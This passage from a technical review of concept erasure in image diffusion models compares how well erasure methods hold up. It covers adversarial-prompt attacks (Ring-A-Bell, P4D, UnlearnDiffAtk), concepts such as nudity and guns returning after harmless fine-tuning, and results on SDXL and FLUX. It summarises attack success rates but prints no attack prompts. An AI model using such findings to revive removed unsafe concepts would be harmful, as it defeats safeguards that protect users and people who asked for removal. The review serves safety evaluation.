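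The test covered ten objects and three styles. The first three columns show how often a classifier found the removed concept, and the last shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts. "Gradient ascent" means training the model to do badly on the target. Kumari and colleagues had tried this crude approach and rejected it.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
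|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The unedited model scored 78.0% on its own pictures. The UCE model recovered most of that score after 10 steps, so UCE had mainly stopped the prompt from triggering the concept. Gradient ascent seems to have destroyed much more of the concept. It also badly damaged unrelated concepts, but the model could still draw about half of them, so general damage can't fully explain its 3.2% score.

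The images the model draws in place of the concept are another clue. If an edit has destroyed the concept but left the guidance intact, the prompt should still steer the model in the same direction, and the model should settle on one nearby substitute. If the edit has disrupted the guidance, the substitutes should vary. Gradient ascent tended to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD's substitutes were more varied. According to the paper, however, disrupted guidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes too.

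Tests can give different results for the same method. One method, based on task vectors, trains a model towards the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The resulting model rarely finished the half-formed pictures, but it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. Destruction of a concept is probably better seen as a matter of degree.

The paper tests none of the four main methods in this report. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so the concept remains in the U-Net. ConceptPrune deletes weights, which seems closer to destroying the concept, but pruned concepts can be partly recovered. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) looked for traces in the starting noise instead of the prompt, and concluded that earlier methods had not truly erased their targets. Outside image generation, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much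 of the apparent success of unlearning to a mismatch between a network's last-layer features and its classifier, which again breaks a link without removing the knowledge.

### Audits of erased models

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) audits an edited model by testing whether it can finish a picture of the removed concept. The auditor takes a picture of the concept from the original model, adds noise up to an intermediate step, and has the edited model remove the noise with an empty prompt. A classifier then gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the result still shows the concept.

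In October 2026, Deng and colleagues applied this audit to eight existing methods, including some built to resist adversarial prompts. The confidence was 0.87 for ESD, 0.72 for AdvUnlearn and 0.65 for STEREO after each had removed nudity from SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. None of the eight scored below 0.60 for objects and styles. Deng and colleagues conclude that resistance to adversarial prompts does not show that a concept is gone, which must be right for AdvUnlearn at least.

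The scores are harder to interpret. A partly noised picture of a church still contains the church's outline, so a model that has learned little about churches might be able to restore it. The obvious control, a model never trained on the concept, is missing, and so is a score for the unedited model. AdvUnlearn's score should be close to the unedited model's, because AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder rather than the U-Net, and the text encoder has little effect when the prompt is empty. Yet ESD, which changes the U-Net, scored higher than AdvUnlearn, and it is hard to see why an edit would make a model better at restoring the concept. The audit also measures how similar the restored picture is to the original, but Deng and colleagues' description of this measure is contradictory, since they treat high similarity as a sign of thorough removal.

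Their own method, AVCE, scored 0.21 on nudity and 0.18 on objects. It edits cross-attention directly, as UCE does, and then also weakens the self-attention layers, which never see the prompt. It averages the features at the places where the prompt changes the picture most, and shrinks the key and value weights along those directions:

W_new = W · (I + κΣ)⁻¹

Σ measures how strongly the concept uses each direction, and κ sets the strength of the edit. With κ = 1, a direction of strength 3 shrinks to a quarter of its original size, and a direction of strength 0 does not change. Deng and colleagues point out that the key and value weights in cross-attention make up only 2.23% of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so an edit confined to them leaves nearly all of the network unchanged.

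AVCE's low scores show that a weight edit can change the audit's result. But AVCE uses signals from the same kind of audit during training, so the test favours it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one audit and did not test whether further training brings a concept back.

Comparing an edited model file with the public original can also reveal which concepts its developer removed, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*. This is a problem if those concepts are people who asked for privacy.

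### Training on something harmless

People often fine-tune public image models to add a pet, a product or a drawing style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) warned early on that such updates can revive removed concepts, and named the problem concept resurgence. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) adds that keeping the weights secret is not enough to prevent this if a company lets customers fine-tune the model through its own service.

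George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They removed "golf ball" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on ten other subjects in turn, from golf clubs to piano keyboards, using 50 generated pictures of each. They used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out of the training pictures. They ran similar tests for styles, celebrities and nudity. The table shows how often a classifier found the target. For the unedited model, the rates were 98% for golf balls and 95% for nudity.

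| Method | Golf ball before | after | Nudity before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 54% | 24% | 73% |
| MACE | 0% | 15% | 16% | 70% |
| Receler | 0% | 4% | 0% | 61% |
| SPM | 29% | 53% | 72% | 73% |
| SalUn | 0% | 46% | – | – |
| UCE | 1% | 11% | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 63% | 96% | – | – |

Nudity came back even in MACE and Receler, which had mostly prevented golf balls from returning. The subjects closest to nudity presumably include some with bare skin, so training on them may have taught nudity more directly than training on golf clubs taught golf balls. Still, Receler's rise from 0% to 61% is alarming for a method designed to be robust.

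The paper's abstract is too strong in saying that unlearned concepts "will revive" after fine-tuning. With UCE, Pikachu appeared in 2% of images and dogs in 5% after all ten rounds, up from 0% for both. But with ESD, the rate for dogs rose from 18% to 100%, mostly within the first four rounds.

*Erased but Recoverable*, from November 2026, used much less training. After removing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers used DreamBooth, a popular method for adding a subject from a few pictures, to teach the model one particular dog from four photographs in 200 steps. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for ordinary prompts before and after the DreamBooth training.

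| Method | Gun before | after | Nudity before | after | Van Gogh before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 44% | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 28% | 54% | 2% | 2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 30% | 52% | 83% | 32% | 40% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 44% | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 2% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 4% |

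Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog brought guns back in almost a quarter of ESD's images. When the fine-tuning used LoRA instead, the rate rose only to 6%, and with Custom Diffusion, which updates a limited set of weights, it rose to 10%.

Forget-Me-Not's rate for guns rose by only 4 points after fine-tuning on the dog, but this is not evidence of durable removal, because it had removed little to begin with. It was still drawing guns in 26% of images before the fine-tuning, more often than ESD did afterwards. If there were 50 prompts, as the rates suggest, ESD went from one image with a gun to 12, which is very unlikely to be chance, and Forget-Me-Not went from 13 to 15, which could easily be. On nudity, where Forget-Me-Not had removed more, its rate rose by 31 points.

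Neither paper tests DoCo, ConceptPrune or AdvUnlearn after fine-tuning on harmless data. AdvUnlearn might keep the concept removed if the user trains only the U-Net, because it changes the text encoder instead. But DreamBooth can also train the text encoder, which could undo the removal.

### Why some scores fell

Some scores under adversarial prompts fell after the dog training, as if the training had strengthened the removal. ESD's rate for guns under the P4D attack fell from 47% to 24%, and Forget-Me-Not's from 26% to 10%. *Erased but Recoverable* doesn't explain these drops.

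After the training, the Forget-Me-Not model produced guns for 30% of ordinary prompts but only 10% of P4D's. Prompts optimised to produce guns should work at least as well as prompts that simply ask for one, so the most likely explanation is a weak attack. The researchers may have reused prompts optimised before the model's weights changed, or the search may have failed on the new weights. With so few prompts, chance also plays a part. The fall in the P4D score does not mean that the concept became harder to reach, because the score on ordinary prompts rose.

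### ResAlign and SHACE

As a remedy, *Safety Alignment Backfires* suggests storing the protection in a separate LoRA, removing it before fine-tuning so that the training can't disturb it, and reattaching it afterwards. This is sensible for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, but it has the same weakness as SPM's add-ons once users have the files.

ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, builds the user's future training into the erasure. It models that training with a Moreau envelope, a mathematical tool that in its standard form looks for weights w that do well on the user's task without moving far from the published weights θ:

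w(θ) = argmin_w [ L_user(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / (2γ) ]

where γ controls how far the user's training can go. The erasure then has to work at w(θ) and not just at θ. Suppose the model draws nudity whenever a certain weight is above 1, and harmless training moves that weight halfway towards 2. An edit that leaves the weight at 0.5 looks successful, but training takes it to 1.25 and nudity returns. The weight has to start at 0 or lower. ResAlign also trains across several fine-tuning set-ups, so that it doesn't depend on one.

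SHACE, the method introduced in *Erased but Recoverable*, decides instead which weights the erasure may touch. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on five subjects with three training methods, and tracked how much each head's output changed. For every head, they compared its eight main output directions before and after, using

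similarity = ‖U_0ᵀ U‖² / 8

where the columns of U_0 and U are those directions. With a single direction, this is the squared cosine of the angle between old and new, so a turn of 30 degrees gives 0.75. Heads scored well if their directions and the size of their output stayed steady in every run. SHACE freezes the 30 steadiest cross-attention heads and runs the erasure on the remaining attention weights, with ESD's reversed guidance and the varied inputs of TICoE.

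The researchers argue that a removal stored in the stable heads would be fragile because later training keeps and reuses those heads. This is debatable, since one could as easily expect a change to last if it is stored in a part that training leaves alone. They show that after fine-tuning, the outputs of stable heads are closer to the original model's than those of other heads, but the erasure may have changed the stable heads less to begin with.

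The paper's ablation leaves it unclear whether the choice of heads matters. With no frozen heads, which makes the method essentially TICoE, guns appeared in 34% of images after fine-tuning on dogs. Freezing the 30 steadiest heads cut this to 6%, but freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least steady ones cut it to 4%. Freezing some heads clearly helped, but for ordinary prompts the choice of heads made no visible difference. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the steadiest heads did better than random ones (16% against 42%), but most of that gap existed before the fine-tuning on dogs.

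SHACE's practical results hold up better than its theory. The main test could have been too easy because it used a dog, one of the five subjects used to choose the heads, but the rate for guns was 4% after training on a person or a vase. It was also 4% with two training methods not used to choose the heads, and 8% after 600 steps instead of 200. The model still learned the dog about as well as the unedited model. Adding the frozen heads to plain ESD lowered its rate after dog training from 24% to 10%.

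After the DreamBooth training on the dog, ResAlign's increases were about as small as SHACE's, at 2 to 4 points, and SHACE mostly ended lower because it had started lower. When the new subjects were a person and a vase, ResAlign's rate for guns rose by 6 and 8 points, while SHACE's rose by 4 both times. The SHACE paper criticises ResAlign for relying on examples of fine-tuning that may not match what users do, but SHACE also uses such examples to choose its heads.

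### Deliberate retraining

All of this concerns users who have no interest in the removed concept. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that SHACE, like other methods that change the weights, offers no general guarantee that a concept will stay removed if someone trains the model on it. Pan, Gao and colleagues had already tried to defend against such training in 2024, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*.

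It is hard to see how a model could be guaranteed not to relearn a removed concept while remaining useful. A model that can learn an unfamiliar dog from four photographs can presumably learn other unfamiliar things too. Even completely destroying the concept would not prevent this, because a model that never knew the concept could still be taught it. Destruction might slow relearning, and a fair test would compare how quickly the edited model and a model trained without the concept learn it.

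### Removing one concept after another

Removal requests also arrive over time, and each new edit trains the model further. In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 one at a time, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls and Van Gogh's style. They averaged results over five removal orders and used a vision-language model as the judge. "Related" concepts are close to a removed one, as Impressionism is to Van Gogh.

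| Method | Removed, after 1 | after 10 | Related kept, after 1 | after 10 | Others kept, after 1 | after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 99% | 96% | 55% | 9% | 77% | 8% |
| UCE | 99% | 96% | 65% | 8% | 39% | 5% |
| MACE | 99% | 97% | 69% | 3% | 83% | 2% |
| Concept Ablation | 95% | 90% | 73% | 34% | 84% | 34% |
| DUGE | 96% | 74% | 70% | 62% | 85% | 73% |
| LACU | 99% | 90% | 84% | 72% | 89% | 87% |

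After ten removals, ESD-x, UCE and MACE had ruined the model, so their high removal rates mean little. DUGE, which was designed for repeated removal, kept much more of the model's abilities but let about a quarter of the removed content through.

George and colleagues blame the accumulated damage partly on fixed anchors. If every prompt about apples has to become "orange", a laptop with an Apple logo and a sliced apple on a board both have to move a long way. Their method, LACU, picks a replacement for each prompt. The laptop gets "a tech company logo" and the board gets "a sliced red fruit". A language model proposes ten candidates, and LACU takes the one with the smallest distance

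d(p, q) = average of ‖ε(x_t, p, t) − ε(x_t, q, t)‖²

which measures how differently the current model removes noise under the two prompts. The same distance identifies the ten concepts nearest to the target, and LACU rehearses these during training. It also penalises large changes to the weights. With fixed anchors in place of this selection, related concepts fell to 41% after ten removals. Each removal takes about an hour on three H100 GPUs.

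This comparison probably understates UCE's performance, since UCE kept only 39% of unrelated concepts after a single removal but did far better in most other tests. UCE also doesn't need to edit an already edited model. A developer who keeps the original weights can add the new concept to the list and repeat the whole calculation, at least until the list reaches hundreds of concepts. LACU's reported results cover at most ten concepts, and George and colleagues note that a deployed model may need hundreds or thousands of removals.

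## Tests on newer image generators

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Many erasure methods edit a part of the model that later open models have changed or dropped.

### What changed after Stable Diffusion 1.5

SDXL still has a U-Net, but a larger one, and it uses two text encoders. SDXL-Turbo is a faster version that needs only one to four steps per image.

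Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer cuts the latent image into small patches, turns each patch into a vector and puts these vectors in one sequence with those of the prompt. Words and patches then attend to each other in the same layers, so FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++*. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two versions of CLIP and the language model T5 as its text encoders. FLUX, which has 12 billion weights, also uses T5.

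Both models learn by flow matching. Training places each noisy latent on a straight line between the clean latent x_0 and the noise ε, and the network predicts the velocity v along that line:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

v = ε − x_0

If a cell is 1 in the clean latent and −0.5 in the noise, it is 0.25 halfway between them, and v is −1.5. Subtracting half of v from 0.25 gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the clean value. One step would be enough if every path were straight, but the paths bend, and FLUX Dev takes 50 steps by default. FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo need at most four because their developers used distillation, which trains a student model to do in a few long steps what a slower teacher model does in many.

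### What each method needs from the old design

ESD needs only the model's predictions with and without the prompt, so researchers can apply it to models that predict velocity instead of noise. DoCo should also work on flow-matching models, since its discriminator compares latents after one step and these models also generate images in steps.

Forget-Me-Not reads the attention paid to a concept's name from separate cross-attention maps. A transformer has one large attention table instead, but each word still has its own column, so a developer could compute a similar loss. However, words also attend to each other in every layer, so neighbouring words can pick up the meaning of "Musk". Fan and colleagues set the target word's column to zero in FLUX. This blocked the concept in simple prompts, but misspellings such as "soccerrs" and "Nikke" still produced it.

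UCE calculates new cross-attention matrices from the prompt's vectors. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors, but a transformer changes them from layer to layer, so the calculation applies only where the prompt enters the model. Ziv and Sharif (2026) applied UCE there in *Haste Makes Waste?*, a study of safety in fast image generators. On 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, it reduced the share of FLUX Dev's images with detected nudity only from 25.6% to 21.1%. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) tests another direct edit on FLUX that, like UCE, takes seconds.

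AdvUnlearn replaces a single CLIP text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and the other two would still pass the word "nude" to the transformer, so a developer would probably have to retrain all three. Searching for adversarial prompts would also take more compute with T5, one of the three, because its representation of a prompt has about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's. Fan and colleagues found that the words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl", so a method that picks related words by comparing T5's vectors could pick the wrong ones.

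ConceptPrune seems the easiest of the four main methods to transfer, because transformers also have feed-forward layers. But it combines masks from the first 9 or 10 of 50 steps, so a four-step model would need a different rule.

### AdvUnlearn and ConceptPrune on newer models

Two papers from October 2026 retest AdvUnlearn and ConceptPrune. Both introduce competing methods, and neither includes Forget-Me-Not or DoCo.

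Deng and colleagues, who developed AVCE, tested AdvUnlearn's nudity removal on SDXL and FLUX. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | SDXL, unedited | SDXL, AdvUnlearn | FLUX, unedited | FLUX, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.4% | 66.3% | 99.2% | 81.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 96.8% | 72.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| P4D | 97.5% | 78.5% | 98.9% | 89.4% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded against AdvUnlearn only 21.13% of the time. On SDXL with ordinary I2P prompts, AdvUnlearn cut detections from 694 to 236, the lowest count among the eight existing methods.

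The FLUX results may reflect how AdvUnlearn was adapted more than they reflect adversarial training. Deng and colleagues used the official AdvUnlearn code but do not explain how they adapted it to models with other text encoders. If they replaced only one encoder, the concept could still pass through another. *Forget-It-All* (2026) reports that most open-source erasure code either doesn't support SDXL's two encoders or performs very badly on that model. The other methods also look unusually weak in Deng and colleagues' tests. Ring-A-Bell's success rate against ESD was 93.5% on FLUX, while Ziv and Sharif measured 70.4% on FLUX Schnell, which should be harder to edit.

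*Concept Acupuncturist* tests ConceptPrune on three models. The table shows the share of images without the target concept, with the average FID in the last column. FID apparently compares the edited model's images with the unedited model's.

| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69.6% | 81.6% | 28.0% | 26.0% | 81.09 |
| SDXL | 100% | 93.6% | 42.0% | 76.0% | 197.32 |
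| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 38.3% | 75.6% | 26.4% | 14.8% | 27.34 |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 71.2% | 66.1% | 21.6% | 21.2% | 37.41 |

ConceptPrune removed more from SDXL than from the other models but damaged it severely. The competing method, ConceptACP, had an average FID of 43.35 on SDXL. ConceptPrune's poor results on SDXL-Turbo are not clearly due to the model's newer design, because this version of ConceptPrune was also weak on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it left churches in 72% of images, compared with 1.9% in Chavhan and colleagues' own test on version 1.5.

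ConceptPrune was the most robust method against adversarial prompts on four-step SDXL-Turbo. It reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity from 36.61% on the unedited model to 1.35%, compared with 5.97% for ConceptACP. The unedited model's low rate suggests that the prompts transferred poorly from another model, so this was a fairly weak attack. SDXL and SDXL-Turbo both have a U-Net, so the test doesn't show how ConceptPrune would perform on a transformer.

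### EraseAnything

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) presented *EraseAnything* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as the first erasure method designed for flow-matching transformers. It trains a LoRA by alternating between two problems, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes. One is to remove the concept, using ESD's reversed guidance, applied to velocities, and a penalty on attention to the concept's name. This penalty resembles Forget-Me-Not's loss but adds up the attention shares without squaring them. Training also shuffles the words of the prompt so that the erasure doesn't depend on their position.

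The other problem protects unrelated concepts. One term keeps the model's predictions for them unchanged. Another is meant to make the attention pattern for "nude" resemble those for unrelated words and differ from that for a synonym such as "naked". A language model picks the unrelated words, which avoids T5's strange neighbours. The published formula for this second term is

L = log [ Σ_k exp(F · F_k / τ) / exp(F · F_syn / τ) ]

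where F is the attention pattern for the target, F_k those for the unrelated words, F_syn the one for the synonym, and τ a constant. Minimising this would do the opposite of what the text describes, since it rewards similarity to the synonym. The sign is presumably a mistake in the formula.

EraseAnything++, the 2026 extension, uses gradient surgery as DoCo does but allows a small conflict ε between removal and retention. In the earlier two-weight example, DoCo's update of (1.5, −1.5) removed the conflict. With ε = 0.4, EraseAnything++ would use (1.3, −1.7), whose product with the retention gradient is −0.4 instead of zero. This lets removal continue when the two goals conflict strongly, with limited harm to retention.

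Other groups have found that ESD often does as well as or better than EraseAnything, for which Gao and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results. On Ziv and Sharif's explicit prompts, EraseAnything reduced the share of FLUX Dev images with detected nudity from 25.6% to 8.2%, and ESD reduced it to 5.7%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, EraseAnything reduced the share from 24.3% to 14.8%, and ESD reduced it to 8.2%. Neither method noticeably reduced image quality on FLUX Dev.

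*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares methods on FLUX Dev by removing three objects at a time. These are averages over its ten sets of objects:

| Method | Erased objects recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything | 20.7% | 55.2% |
| ESD | 23.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 1.9% | 61.3% |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 3.4% | 72.4% |

EraseAnything removed slightly more than ESD but damaged other objects more, and Concept Ablation did better than EraseAnything on both measures. So a method from 2023 can still work well on a transformer if it depends only on the model's predictions. But settings may not carry over between the new models. *GEM* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 needed much shorter training to avoid removing too much.

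### Minimalist Concept Erasure

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, return to the idea behind ConceptPrune and switch off neurons, but they learn which ones to switch off. Their loss compares only finished images:

L = E[ ‖F(x_T, c) − F*(x_T, ∅)‖² ] + β · E[ ‖F(x_T, r) − F*(x_T, r)‖² ]

Here F(x_T, c) is the image that the masked model generates from starting noise x_T and target prompt c, F* is the original model, and r is a harmless prompt. Given the target prompt, the masked model should generate what the original generates from an empty prompt. Training has to trace each neuron's effect back through every generation step, so to save memory it stores only each step's result and recomputes the rest.

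The paper tests the method on FLUX Schnell. The figures show how often a concept still appeared, or how often an attack succeeded.

| Test | Unedited | ESD | Concept Ablation | Minimalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary prompts | 64% | 22% | 42% | 4% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 79–83% | 45–59% | 54–63% | 12–19% |
| Nudity, P4D | 47% | 36% | 31% | 19% |
| Guns, knives and drugs | 100% | 78% | 90% | 43% |
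| Film and comic characters | 100% | 81% | 11% | 10% |
| Art styles | 37% | 4% | 8% | 1% |

FID rose only from 40.4 to 41.3 after nudity removal. The result for guns, knives and drugs was much weaker, perhaps because these objects take up little of the picture.

The paper also tested which layers to mask. Masking only feed-forward neurons left nudity in 58% of images and raised FID to 65.3. Masking the normalisation layers as well, which rescale values inside the network, lowered the nudity rate to 4%. Feed-forward layers alone may therefore be a poor target in FLUX, which is a reason for caution about using ConceptPrune on transformers. Better settings might have improved the result, though.

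### Models that generate in a few steps

Fast models can be less safe even before anyone edits them. Ziv and Sharif detected nudity in 24.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a faster model distilled from it. They also distilled FLUX Dev into a faster model, FLUX SCFM, and the rate rose from 25.6% to 32.8%. Running FLUX Dev with 16 steps instead of 50 raised the rate slightly, to 28.1%.

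They conclude that erasure is also markedly less effective on few-step models. More nudity did remain in every student than in its teacher after the same edit, but the students also started with more. The relative reductions give a more mixed picture:

| Method | 3.5 Large (teacher) | 3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66% | 53% | 78% | 74% |
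| EraseAnything | 39% | 7% | 68% | 50% |
| UCE | 24% | 30% | 18% | 15% |

EraseAnything clearly works less well on distilled models, but ESD removed almost as large a share from FLUX SCFM as from FLUX Dev, and UCE removed a larger share from Turbo than from its teacher. In an extreme case reported in *Concept Acupuncturist*, ESD left one-step SDXL-Turbo practically unchanged.

Ziv and Sharif trace part of the problem to guidance. Distillation builds classifier-free guidance into the student's prompted prediction. In the two-number example for ESD, a built-in guidance scale of 3.5 would stretch the direction towards Van Gogh from (0.4, −0.2) to (1.4, −0.7). The direction can also turn, because distillation doesn't train the unprompted prediction directly. The cosine similarity between Turbo's directions and its teacher's was only 0.30. As a result, ESD changes the student too much and partly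 in the wrong direction. Turbo was also about twice as sensitive as its teacher to small changes in its weights.

This explanation fits FLUX SCFM less well. Its direction was much closer to its teacher's (similarity 0.64) and it was hardly more sensitive, yet EraseAnything still left twice as much nudity in FLUX SCFM as in FLUX Dev.

The proposed remedy, DICE, keeps ESD's target and EraseAnything's attention penalty but trains on different noisy latents, made by adding a random amount of noise to the fast model's finished pictures. This keeps training from concentrating on the noisiest steps, where the direction is least reliable. Another loss term keeps the edited model's predictions close to the original fast model's. Detected nudity fell from 32.3% to 3.2% on Turbo and from 23.5% to 4.6% on FLUX Schnell, with little loss of image quality. However, a second detector, the safety checker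 from the first Stable Diffusion, still flagged 43% of Turbo's images and 27% of Schnell's. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 26.5% of prompts for Turbo and 45.5% for Schnell, though the test sets apparently had only 34 and 33 prompts.

### Use in released products

These experiments used openly released weights, so they don't show whether companies apply concept erasure to the models in their own products. Fan and colleagues mention two safeguards in released software, neither of which removes a concept from a trained model: the filtered training data of Stable Diffusion 2 and the safety checker in Diffusers, a popular software library for running image models.

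Some concepts may already be weak in FLUX before any editing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that it may lack many art styles, since the unedited model produced a recognisable style in only 37% of their tests. Filtered training data, or captions without artists' names, could have the same effect as concept erasure.
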